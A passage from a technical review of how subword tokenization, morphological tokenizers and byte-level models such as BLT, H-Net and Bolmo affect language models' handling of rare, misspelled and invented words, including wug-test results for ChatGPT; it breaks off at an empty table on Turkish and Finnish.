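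Prefixes benefited almost twice as much as suffixes. WordPiece has separate tokens for the start and the inside of a word, and it often has a stem such as "annoying" only as a start token. After "super", it must build that stem from smaller pieces, as in super + ann + oy + ing. It broke up the stem in about 90% of prefixed words, compared with half of suffixed ones. The worst errors occurred when a piece spelled an unrelated word. BERT split "overseasoned" into overseas + oned and gave the correct class, negative, an average probability of 0.22, compared with DelBERT's 0.96. It split "inkinetic" into ink + ine + tic and gave the correct class 0.04, compared with DelBERT's 0.98. Hofmann and colleagues chose these examples because the two models differed greatly on them.

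DelBERT's lead may come from isolating the stem. For predicting a word's topic, the stem alone worked about as well as the whole word under BERT's ordinary splits, or better. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, argues that morphological splitting in effect turns a word back into its root, which the model already knows as a single token. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that models build meanings out of parts. But the affixes did contribute, since DelBERT beat the stem-only version on all three sources, including by 6.6 points on reviews, where a prefix like "un-" can reverse a word's sentiment.

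### A program that sorts splits

DelBERT's method covers only words formed with affixes. For a broader test, *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* introduced umLabeller, a program that classifies how tokenizers split over half a million English words. It labels a word "vocab" if the word is a single token, "n/a" if the program's database of word structure lacks it, and "morph" or "alien" otherwise.

To choose between the last two, umLabeller lists every way of dividing the word into n meaningful parts, where n is the number of tokens. A part may contain several morphemes, so "motivated" can be motivate + ed or motive + ated. The program then finds the division that agrees with the tokenizer's split in the most places. If m is the number of tokens that agree, the split is

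alien if m < n − 1, and morphological if m ≥ n − 1

One token may therefore fail to match, which allows for spelling changes such as the dropped "y" of "theory" in theor + iz + ing. This also makes the test lenient, since a two-token split counts as alien only if both tokens fail. Step + stones passes, for example, but steps + tones does not. Two computational linguists from the project checked 300 labels and judged 98% of them correct.

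The paper uses the program to construct an attack on a version of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The model assigned a 98.8% probability that "A person is jogging" follows from "A woman in orange sunglasses jogs". When "shogging" replaced "jogging" and "embogs" replaced "jogs", the probability was still 83.6%. The model may have treated the new verbs as related because they share letters, but the rest of the two sentences would also support the same answer.

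### The Out-of-Vocabulary Generalization Challenge

The same paper tested four models on three yes-or-no tasks and grouped the test words using umLabeller. Two of the tasks tested words that did not appear in the task's own training examples, and the third tested subwords that did not.

The first task is to judge whether a definition fits a word. The wrong definitions are deliberately tricky because they belong to words that look similar. For instance, "mouther" is paired with "a wind from the south", the definition of "souther". The second task is to judge whether a word has a given type of structure, for example whether "overpressing" is a compound (it is not). The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50.

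| Model | Definition: single token | Definition: morphological | Definition: alien | Structure: single token | Structure: morphological | Structure: alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 84.8 |

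Every model did better on morphological splits than on alien ones, by 4 to 7 points on definitions and 3 to 7 on structure. On definitions, words kept as single tokens scored about 21 points higher on average than morphologically split words, a much larger gap than the one between the two kinds of split.

In the third task, the models judged whether two words are related in meaning, as "visitor" and "traveler" are, and here the order changed. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 89.6% when both words had morphological splits, 77.7% when both had alien splits, and 75.4% when both were single tokens. The 89.6% is based on few examples, because pairs of two morphologically split words made up 4% to 8% of the 1,133 test pairs, or roughly 43 to 91 pairs per model. Good splits can't be the whole explanation, since three of the four models also did better on pairs of alien splits than on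 pairs of single tokens. The groups probably differed in other ways that made some of them easier.

That possibility also affects the first two tasks. The Challenge compares different words without matching the groups for frequency, whereas Hofmann and colleagues compared two splits of the same word. Single tokens are mostly common words, which explains much of their lead on definitions. If alien splits fall more often on rare words than morphological splits do, rarity could explain part of the remaining gap. Some test words, such as "ovum", had surely occurred in pretraining. The models are small, date from 2018 to 2021, and were tested only in English. The results fit the view that alien splits hurt performance, but they don't show by how much on their own.

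### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

If larger models depended on good splits, they should perform much worse on text split at random. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* on three models trained to follow instructions, using 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They left the text of each question unchanged but replaced its standard tokens with a random choice of smaller ones, or with single characters. The models had no extra training for this. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model retained.

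| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These shares somewhat overstate how well the models did, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and guessing alone earns part of the score. On MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, Llama 3.1 fell from 68.2% to 44.2% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 65% of its normal score, but only 44% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, all three models could clearly still interpret much of the text.

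For some tasks, unusual tokens even helped. Llama 3.1's accuracy at describing what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when the question was split into single characters. On sums with ten-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left.

Models that had only been pretrained could not respond properly. Given a recipe request split into single characters, one replied with strings like "haviin gauests at your hoome". The reply was misspelled but evidently reflected some of the request's meaning. Zheng and colleagues concluded that such models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and continue in the same style. Later training on instructions and replies teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

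Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2 7B through its training and found that the ability to handle non-standard tokens develops gradually. They gave the model programming problems in standard and non-standard tokens and compared its internal representations at the end of the problem. As pretraining went on, the representations grew more alike in every layer they examined except the last, where they grew less alike. The model got better at writing the programs with both kinds of input, most sharply when instruction training began, but its success rate always stayed lower with non-standard tokens. It also solved a few problems only when they were in non-standard tokens. Jain and colleagues describe the model's insensitivity to how text is split as substantial but incomplete.

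This evidence contradicts the BERT results less directly than it may seem to. Benchmark questions consist of ordinary words, which the models have seen many times in their standard form. A model that reads j + o + g + g + i + n + g has to recognise a word it already knows. It may not know "templatize", and Hofmann and colleagues expected splits to matter for such words. Their results for frequent words, where ordinary splits did no harm, agree with *Broken Tokens?*. Neither experiment shows what happens when a large model reads a truly new word in unfamiliar pieces.

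### False resemblances and hidden parts

One anecdote suggests that the pieces of a very rare word can shape a large model's answer. "Besperple" is an archaic word, formed with the prefix "be-", that means something like "bespatter". *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) reports that ChatGPT instead divided it into "bes", for covering, and "perple", for spattering or sprinkling. The tokenizer probably splits the word in the same place. ChatGPT got the overall meaning about right. This is a single example, so the matching split could be chance.

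Haslett tested the same idea systematically, using Chinese. Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, share the "grass" radical. A language model's input does not include the strokes, but UTF-8 gives each character three bytes and arranges characters by radical, so those that share a radical often begin with the same bytes, and hence with the same token. Because the match is imperfect, Haslett could separate the effect of the token from that of the radical.

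The Chinese characters for "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) begin with the same GPT-4o token but have different radicals, "horse" and "bone", while "camel" and "extra horse" (驸) share the "horse" radical but not the first token. Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether such pairs contain the same radical. All three did far better than chance, but a shared first token made each more likely to answer yes. GPT-4o and Llama answered yes more often for pairs like camel and tailbone than for pairs like camel and extra horse. A shared token also raised the models' ratings of two characters' similarity in meaning by about 0.3 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale, after controlling for radicals and the similarity of the characters' fastText vectors.

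A token can also be too large. When two characters did share a radical, GPT-4 gave the right answer an average probability of 99% if each character was split into three single bytes, but only 22% if each was one token. The single-token characters were more common, so familiarity should have favoured them. Three-byte characters with the same radical almost always begin with the same byte, so the model could succeed by comparing tokens alone. Haslett argues that whole-character tokens remove this clue. This result complicates the case for morphological splits, because a Chinese character is normally a morpheme, and GPT-4 did worse when the token matched the morpheme.

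The last experiment, in 12 European languages, asked models which of five words was unlike the others. In one English example, all five words end in "-ing", but GPT-4's tokenizer makes "ing" the last token of "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping", while "whimpering" ends in the token "pering". Across all the languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd token 34% of the time and Llama picked it 26% of the time, where chance is 20%. The words were all fairly common, so exposure to them in training had not removed the effect. But these questions had no good answer, so even a faint influence could decide the choice. When one word did have a different suffix, the two GPT models chose it over 90% of the time.

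Haslett, Chan and Hsiao found in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (2025) that shared tokens distort judgments of meaning in other languages too. They took pairs of related and unrelated words in 17 languages and compared GPT-4o's ratings of how related the words were with the similarity of their fastText vectors. The correlation was 0.22 for pairs that didn't share a token and 0.05 for pairs that did, mainly because GPT-4o gave high ratings to dissimilar words that shared a token. The correlation also fell for Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations, from 0.26 to 0.14.

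The same study found that tokens are less arbitrary than they look. People recognise a word faster just after reading one with the same ending, as with the French "aspirine" and "morphine", which both end in the token "ine". The effect was larger when the shared ending was a token than when it was another string of letters. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore resemble something human readers do.

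### How well tokens fit different languages

A token that is not a morpheme can still be informative. The GPT tokenizers split "encodings" into enc + odings and "encodified" into enc + od + ified. "Enc" is an alien piece, but it connects the two words. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) measured how common such connections are in 41 languages. They compared pairs of words that share a token with pairs that share an equally long string of letters. For example, "baton" and "bathe" share GPT-4's token "bat", while "baton" and "glutton" share only the letters "ton".

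Word pairs that shared a token were closer in meaning than pairs that did not, and more often shared a morpheme. Yet among pairs that shared both, GPT-4o's token was identical to the morpheme only 42% of the time. Counting how often tokens coincide with morphemes, as umLabeller does, therefore misses the information in shared tokens that don't match the morpheme exactly.

The fit was much worse outside the Latin alphabet. GPT-2's tokens were more informative than equally long strings only in the 26 languages with Latin script, and GPT-4's only in languages with Latin or Cyrillic script. In Arabic, 63% of the words in the sample began with the same single-byte GPT-4 token, which carries almost no information about any of them. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary corrected much of this. By one of the two measures, though, its tokens still had no clear advantage in Greek, Japanese, Chinese or Korean.

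It is harder to establish whether a poor fit makes a model worse at a language. Haslett and Cai found that GPT-4's MMLU scores depended more on informative tokens in languages with little text on the internet, where a model has less chance to memorise words whole. But the languages with informative tokens also tend to be the ones spelled most like English, which could produce the same pattern.

Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen asked in 2024 why models do worse in languages with complex word structure. According to *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the fit between tokens and morphemes cannot explain the gap without also considering the amount of training data and the number of bytes a language needs to express the same content. If one language needs twice as many bytes as another, a training file of the same size holds only half as much content, so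 a model could do worse in that language however well its tokenizer splits the words. Haslett and colleagues cite two studies within single languages, a 2024 experiment on Spanish plurals and a 2023 one on biomedical terms, in which models did about equally well whether or not the tokens matched morphemes.

### Puzzles in languages the models do not know

Choudhary and colleagues came closer to testing truly unseen words. They used puzzles in the style of the Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants see some sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then have to translate new ones. The collection has 629 puzzles in 41 languages with little written text. To exclude puzzles that a model might have memorised, they first posed them without the example sentences and dropped those GPT-4o could still answer.

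All ten models did worse on puzzles that depended more on word structure. The correlation between a puzzle's number of morphological features and a model's score ranged from −0.22 for Llama 2 7B, which solved few puzzles of any kind, to −0.64 for GPT-4o, which had the best average score, at 49%.

They then took nine puzzles on which the models had done badly and marked the boundaries between morphemes with spaces or the @ sign. Llama 3 70B improved on eight of the nine, and its average score rose from about 27% to 50%. On a puzzle in Kutenai, a language of western North America, its score rose from 40% to 100%. In Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language whose verbs contain many morphemes, the model still solved nothing. The three smallest Llama models hardly benefited.

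Choudhary and colleagues take this as a sign that languages need their own tokenizers. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Finding the boundaries is a large part of solving such a puzzle, and the marked version shows them, which would make it easier for a student too. Isolating the effect of the tokens would require changing the split without changing the text, as *Broken Tokens?* did.

### Tokenizers that respect morphemes

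Several groups have built tokenizers that take word structure into account. MorphBPE, which Ehsaneddin Asgari and colleagues described in 2025, learns merges as ordinary BPE does but blocks any merge that would cross a morpheme boundary. Choudhary and colleagues report that models using it learned faster and that its tokens matched morphemes better in languages with different kinds of word structure. The method is designed to match morphemes better, and faster learning reduces the computation needed for training, but neither result shows that the finished model understands new words better.

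The best kind of token also seems to vary by language. Choudhary and colleagues cite work in which morphologically informed subwords suited Turkish, while single characters worked better for Hindi word structure. The vocabularies of the large commercial models have been growing, which prevents some bad splits by keeping more words whole. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, compared with GPT-4's 100,000, and it splits 57% of the Chinese characters in Haslett's sample, while GPT-4 splits 89%. However, a bigger vocabulary helps only with words that were frequent when the tokenizer was trained.

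A morphological tokenizer can divide a new word only if it already has the word's parts. DelBERT's program can divide "superbizarre" because BERT's vocabulary lists "super" as a prefix and "bizarre" as a stem. It finds no known stem in "wug", and a blend such as "slopaganda" has no clean boundary between its parts.

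## Models that read characters or bytes, from 2021

Some researchers have dropped the learned vocabulary instead of looking for a better tokenizer. A byte model reads and writes text as UTF-8 bytes, so its vocabulary has little more than 256 tokens. Unlike GPT-2's tokenizer, it doesn't merge bytes into larger tokens.

### The case for bytes and the cost

Subword tokens hide spelling from a model, which may receive "probability" as two numbered tokens that don't show the word contains two b's. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, blame tokenization for models' sensitivity to typos, weak grasp of spelling and unequal treatment of languages. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, argue more broadly that tokenization is a handcrafted step left over in a field that has otherwise advanced by letting networks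 learn everything from raw data. A network that learned where to divide text might avoid mistakes such as splitting "superbizarre" after "superb".

UTF-8 uses three bytes for a Hindi letter and only one for an English letter, so byte models do not treat all languages alike. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) favour byte models but point out that these models still have a tokenizer, UTF-8, and that it suits the Latin script best.

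The main objection to bytes is their cost. "Probability" takes 11 steps instead of two. Hwang and colleagues equate 8,192 bytes of English with about 1,792 GPT-2 tokens, a ratio of 4.6. Some of a transformer's layers process each position separately, so they do 4.6 times as much work on the bytes. Its attention layers compare each position with itself and every earlier one, which takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for n positions:

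tokens: 1,792 × 1,793 / 2 ≈ 1.6 million

bytes: 8,192 × 8,193 / 2 ≈ 33.6 million

That is 21 times as many comparisons. In large models, as Pagnoni and colleagues note, most of the computation happens in the layers that process positions separately, so faster attention alone would not solve the problem.

Two models from 2021 dealt differently with the extra computation that long sequences require. *ByT5* (2021) describes a transformer that processes every byte without shortening the sequence. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, the model handled noisy text better than comparable subword models and was competitive with them on a quarter of the training data, but it took a great deal of computation to run. CANINE, a small model that reads text but does not generate it, shortened the sequence of characters before its main layers. It outperformed multilingual BERT, its subword equivalent, on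 tasks in many languages. Later designs also shorten the sequence, but where they divide it depends on the text.

### The Byte Latent Transformer

Pagnoni and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) to save its large network for difficult predictions. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the M is there, the rest of "Mozart" is easy. BLT therefore groups bytes into patches. A patch is about as long as a subword token, but it does not come from a fixed list, and the model can still use the bytes inside it. The process has five steps:

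1. A separate byte model with 100 million weights reads the text and estimates the probability of every possible next byte.
2. A program measures how uncertain each estimate is and starts a new patch where the uncertainty is high.
3. A small network, the local encoder, turns the bytes of each patch into one vector. It first adds to each byte's embedding the embeddings of the strings of three to eight bytes that end there, much as fastText adds up its n-grams.
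4. A large transformer runs once per patch.
5. Another small network, the local decoder, uses the result to write the next patch one byte at a time.

The measure of uncertainty in step 2 is the entropy of the next byte:

H_i = −Σ_v p(v) × log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that byte i has the value v, given the bytes before it, and the sum runs over all 256 values. A new patch starts at byte i if H_i is greater than a threshold θ. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0.08 bits if one value has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, and 4 bits if 16 values are equally likely. At a threshold of 1 bit, only the second case would start a new patch.

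*KazByte* (2026), which describes an adaptation of Qwen models to Kazakh, notes that rare characters and the starts of words get their own patches under this rule. An unfamiliar word should therefore get more patches, and so more computation, than a familiar one of the same length. But the boundaries depend on uncertainty, so they need not fall between meaningful parts. In one of Pagnoni and colleagues' examples, the name "George R.R. Martin" is split into the patches "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin".

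Repetitive text becomes so predictable that the patches grow too long. For their largest model, Pagnoni and colleagues therefore cleared the small model's context at every new line. They also started patches where the entropy rose sharply from one byte to the next, instead of where it passed a fixed level.

The BLT model had 8 billion weights and was trained on the same amount of text, with the same computation, as a model using Llama 3's tokenizer. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven general tests, against 60.0% for the subword model. Its patches averaged 4.5 bytes, about the length of Llama 3's tokens, so the computation saved by patching offset the extra computation needed to process bytes.

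### H-Net

BLT relies on a separate model, trained in advance, to place its boundaries. H-Net, the design by Hwang and colleagues, learns its boundaries along with everything else. An encoder first computes a vector for each byte from the text so far. The network then compares neighbouring vectors:

p_t = ½ × (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

Here q_t and k_{t−1} are learned transformations of the vectors for the current byte and the previous one. p_t ranges from 0, when they point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk begins wherever p_t is at least 0.5. Only the vectors at these boundaries go to the large main network. H-Net then copies each of the network's outputs to all the bytes up to the next boundary, and a decoder combines it with the encoder's vectors to predict the next byte.

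A yes-or-no boundary is hard to learn. Training makes small adjustments, and a small change in p_t usually leaves the decision as it was. H-Net therefore blends the main network's output for each chunk with the outputs before it:

z̄_t = P_t × ẑ_t + (1 − P_t) × z̄_{t−1}

In this formula, t counts chunks, ẑ_t is the main network's output, and P_t is the value of p at the chunk's boundary. At P = 1 the new output replaces the old one, and at P = 0.5 the two have equal weight. A slight change in P now changes the prediction slightly, so the model can learn during training whether a boundary helped.

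The network could still cheat by making every byte a boundary, which would give the main network more steps. A penalty discourages this:

penalty = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1) × F × G + (1 − F) × (1 − G)]

F is the share of bytes that start a chunk, G is the average of p_t, and N is the desired chunk length. If N is 6, the penalty is 1 when F and G are both one sixth, 1.2 when no byte starts a chunk, and 6 when every byte does. In practice, the chunks came out at just under five bytes.

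H-Net placed most of its boundaries at spaces, although it was given no definition of a word. When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces, it often still divided the text between words. A two-stage version, which groups its chunks into larger chunks, also marked the first letters of words and joined some phrases, such as "the backbone". These boundaries show that H-Net finds words, but show little about whether it would divide a new word into meaningful parts.

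The two-stage H-Net averaged 58.2% on seven general tests, while a subword transformer of 1.3 billion weights averaged 55.5% with the same data and computation. The advantage depends on shortening the sequence. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on bytes, without patches or chunks. These models beat subword transformers with the same number of weights, but lost to subword models given equal training computation. The byte transformers still developed something like chunks. When one copied text without spaces, its middle layers drew mostly on positions near the ends of words.

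### Converting existing models

Training a competitive byte model from scratch is expensive. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that this is why all leading language models still used subwords in late 2025. Their model, Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), starts from Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model. They first kept the main transformer unchanged and trained new parts for reading and writing bytes, so that the combined model would behave like Olmo 3. They then trained everything together on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of the amount typically used for pretraining.

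Bolmo also learns to copy the subword tokenizer's boundaries, with over 99% accuracy. When reading a prompt, it looks one byte ahead to decide where a patch ends. In "flowerbed", for example, it can end a patch after "flower" only if it can tell that the next letter is "b" and not the "s" of "flowers". In its standard form, Bolmo mostly keeps the old tokenizer's splits, including the bad ones, but it gains access to the letters inside each piece.

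The conversion lowered Bolmo's average on mathematics from 55.3% to 48.9%. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained a copy of Olmo 3 further on the same text, still with subwords, and its average fell to 49.8%, so the switch to bytes caused little of the loss.

In *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted the larger Qwen3.8-27B to bytes without using patches. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 by deleting every merged token, then continued its training on Wikipedia and on text the original model had written. The byte version matched the original on several mathematics, programming and knowledge tests, but scored four to six points lower on a Chinese exam and some other tests. It also writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed.

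Partway through training, the converted model could not translate any of 12 technical terms from English into Chinese, although it could often answer questions about the same concepts in English. It later got all 12 right, but some other knowledge never fully returned. When it had to choose which of four characters sounded like a given one, without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. A model with whole-character tokens can store such facts in each character's own embedding, whereas a byte model has to assemble the character from three bytes that also occur in many other characters.

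A third route is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports that a byte model with about a billion weights eventually overtakes a distilled subword model, but needs about 31% more computation on the same data.

### How subword models can spell

Subword models can spell even though their input contains no letters. In 2022 Kaushal and Mahowald found that simple classifiers could judge, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contained a particular letter. One likely source of this information is variation in how text is split into tokens. A typo or a capital letter can split a word that is usually a single token into several smaller ones. Because these tokens appear in similar contexts, the model learns to link the large token to the smaller ones, and eventually to single letters. Training text also contains words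 that people have spelled out.

CUTE, a 2024 benchmark by Edman, Schmid and Fraser, tests whether models can use this knowledge. Its 14 tasks include spelling a word, choosing which of two words is spelled more like a third, and inserting, replacing or swapping letters. For example, swapping "h" and "a" in "that" should give "taht".

Qwen3.8-27B, a current subword model, spelled every test word correctly when answering directly, but succeeded at only 37% of letter replacements and 21% of insertions. The byte version succeeded at 71% and 44%. When the models could reason in writing before answering, their overall scores were much closer, at 89.4% for the original and 91.2% for the byte version. A reasoning model can write a word out letter by letter and then work on the letters, although this may take hundreds or thousands of tokens per question.

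The table compares CUTE scores from four studies, without written reasoning for Qwen3.8.

| Study | Byte model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 54.1 | 27.5 |
| Minixhofer and colleagues, 7 billion | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 27 billion | 84.0 | 75.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion | 99.9 | 80.8 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. The smallest byte model that Wang and colleagues tested has only 200 million weights, yet it scored 99.2, well above the reasoning version of a model over a hundred times its size. Differences in training or testing must explain much of that gap.

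BLT's lead partly reflects how the subword models responded to the prompts. Pagnoni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, which scored 0% on choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was probably not answering in the required form. They acknowledge that subword models might do better with other prompts. When Minixhofer and colleagues gave each model four worked examples, Olmo 3 scored 56.9 and BLT 52.3.

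Bolmo provides the best evidence of what bytes themselves contribute. Its training text included a small set of exercises in the style of CUTE, with words not in the benchmark. Olmo 3's CUTE score rose from 56.9 to 72.9 after further training on the same text, and Bolmo reached 78.6. Practice therefore accounts for 16 points of the difference, and the switch to bytes for about six. Zhang and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.8 no matching extra training, so their nine-point gap may have a similar explanation. Access to letters is not enough without practice. In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, two H-Net models scored 17.4 and 24.2, below the 27.5 of a subword model of similar size.

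### Typos

The evidence that byte models tolerate damaged text comes from better-matched comparisons. Pagnoni and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both used HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage, and both corrupted the text in five ways. Within each study, the byte and subword models were trained with the same amount of text and computation. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25.

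| Change to the text | Llama 3 tokens | BLT | GPT-2 tokens | H-Net, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 10% of characters missing | 53.8 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 45.6 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 31.1 |

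H-Net's largest gains are on capital letters. Its lead is about the same on text with missing characters, which most resemble real typing errors, as on clean text (4.0 points and 4.2 points). But BLT's lead grows from 1.5 points on clean text to 4.4 with missing characters and 9.6 with repeated ones.

A subword model can also become more robust through more training. Llama 3.1, trained on about 16 times as much text, averaged 64.3% over the five kinds of damage, the same as BLT. Reading bytes seems to let a model learn this robustness from less text.

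### Languages with little training text

Pagnoni and colleagues compared the same two 8-billion-weight models on translation between English and 27 other languages. Translating into English, BLT averaged a BLEU score of 14.0, against 12.1 for the subword model. Its lead was largest in languages with less training text and their own scripts, such as Bengali (12.7 against 4.7) and Armenian (6.3 against 1.7), though these translations were still poor. Translating from English, BLT led by only half a point on average, and it did worse than the subword model in some widely used languages, such as Vietnamese (23.7 against 28.4).

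These gains may come more from how BLT groups bytes, and from its embeddings for longer strings of bytes, than from reading bytes. Reading bytes alone doesn't explain them, since subword tokenizers often split such scripts into single bytes too.

Results in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, give similar evidence for H-Net. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage H-Net scored 66.3%, while a transformer with Llama 3's tokenizer scored 59.9%. A version of H-Net that could divide text only at spaces and similar characters scored 62.9%, so learning where to divide the text accounted for about half of the improvement.

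### Inflection and unfamiliar words

Inflection is closer to the wug test. ByT5's developers trained it and its subword counterpart, mT5, to inflect words in 90 languages, convert words between scripts and predict pronunciations. *ByT5* reports that the byte model outperformed mT5 "by large margins". The inflection data came from the series of competitions in which training and test sets often shared words, so the inflection result may partly reflect better memory for those words.

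*Linguistically inspired morphological inflection with a sequence to sequence model* (2020) avoided this problem by holding out 100 words in each of 17 languages, along with all their inflected forms. Small character-based networks got over 96% of the forms right in four languages, including Lithuanian and Faroese. Adding information about morphemes improved accuracy in 15 of the 17 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. A network can therefore inflect many unseen words correctly from spelling alone, but the Spanish verb networks, which worked sound by sound, show that good scores on real words do not guarantee humanlike answers on invented ones.

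On a test of converting spelling to sounds, BLT, which reads bytes, scored 13.0 and its matched subword model scored 11.8. Llama 3.1, which was trained on more text, scored 18.9, so the extra text helped considerably more than reading bytes did.

Some experiments use invented words, but only to test whether a model can tell them from real ones. *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022) paired real words with made-up ones whose sounds and sound pairs were about as common, and compared the probabilities a model gave them. Recurrent networks using characters and ones using BPE both gave the real word the higher probability about 80% of the time, even when it had never occurred in their training data. Guessing would give 50%, so both must have learned something general about how real words are built. A model with whole words and UNK scored below chance, because it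 gave UNK a higher probability than many of the real words.

*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that character models distinguished words from non-words easily and consistently, while subword models struggled. The character models also learned words before grammar, whereas the subword models learned both at the same time. This is good evidence that character models learn which strings are words more readily than subword models do. But a model that correctly gives "wug" a low probability, as an unfamiliar word, might still fail to form "wugs" or to work out from a sentence what a wug is.

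None of these studies tests a large byte model and a matched subword model on inflecting, deriving or defining the same nonce words. Bolmo and the further-trained copy of Olmo 3 would suit such a comparison because they share a main network and additional training text, which Ai2 has published.

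## How large models inflect and derive invented words, from 2023

General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT learn plurals and past tenses from the same text as everything else, whereas the networks that learned English past tenses or Spanish verbs were trained only on pairs of forms. Since 2023, several groups have used wug tests to measure how well general-purpose models apply what they learned to invented words.

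### ChatGPT in four languages

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They invented words in four languages:

- 50 English verbs, made by changing one or two letters of real irregular verbs. ChatGPT had to give the past tense.
- 174 German nouns, for which it had to give the plural.
- 123 Tamil verbs, built from the syllables of real verb roots. It again had to give the past tense.
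- 10 Turkish roots for each of four tasks. The easiest task was to add one ending, and the other three were to replace one set of endings with another.

Speakers disagree about how to inflect invented words, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the five forms native speakers gave most often. In Turkish, where fixed sound rules determine the endings, they accepted only one form. To get a human baseline, they scored each speaker against the others in the same way. They also trained five programs designed for inflection on roughly 1,500 to 10,000 examples per language. They prompted ChatGPT in six ways, using a long or a short prompt with no worked examples, one, or several. The table gives accuracy in percent.

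| Language | ChatGPT, worst prompt | ChatGPT, best prompt | Best specialised program | Average speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.4 | 82.8 | 100 | 87.6 |
| German | 85.4 | 88.9 | 94.3 | 87.9 |
| Tamil | 0 | 43.4 | 63.3 | 43.9 |
| Turkish, one ending | 3.0 | 59.0 | 68.0 | not measured |

Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that claims of human-like language skills were premature. Their figures support this for English and Turkish, but ChatGPT with its best prompt matched the average speaker in German and Tamil. The Tamil baseline comes from only five speakers, who often disagreed, and a single root changes a Turkish score by ten percentage points. On the three harder Turkish tasks, ChatGPT averaged at most 33%.

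The English result is the most surprising, because the most popular past tense of every invented verb was regular. Always adding "-ed", with the usual spelling changes, would have scored 100%, and a simple program that learns prefix and suffix rules did score 100%. ChatGPT often gave the correct past tense of a real word instead, such as "did" for "dedo", "blushed" for "blus" and "fried" for "fride". In German, it gave "Institute", the plural of a real word, as the plural of "Instite". The researchers call this a real-word bias and found it mostly in English and German, the two languages with the most training text.

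They suggest that the prompt leads ChatGPT to a point in its internal space of word representations, and that if a common real word lies close to that point, ChatGPT writes that word rather than attaching an ending to a stem. They did not look inside the network to check. The test words may also have encouraged real words as answers, because a verb that differs from a real one by a letter or two looks like a typo, and users who make typos usually want the model to read the intended word.

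The number of tokens in an invented word had no significant effect on accuracy. German speakers extend the plural endings "-en" and "-s" most readily to new nouns. ChatGPT exaggerated this tendency, often using these endings on nouns for which most speakers chose "-e".

### Long words in Turkish and Finnish

Words in a language like Turkish can take several endings rather than just one. "Küçüklüğümüzden", for example, adds three endings to "küçük" ("small") and means roughly "from our childhood". *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* tested whether models can build such words. Each prompt gave a root and a scrambled list of endings, and the model had to join them all in the right order. A second version replaced the real root with an invented one and gave the real root as its meaning. The test used 1,049 Turkish words and 480 Finnish ones. The table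 gives accuracy in percent after five worked examples.

| | Turkish, real root | Turkish, invented root | Finnish, real root | Finnish, invented root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
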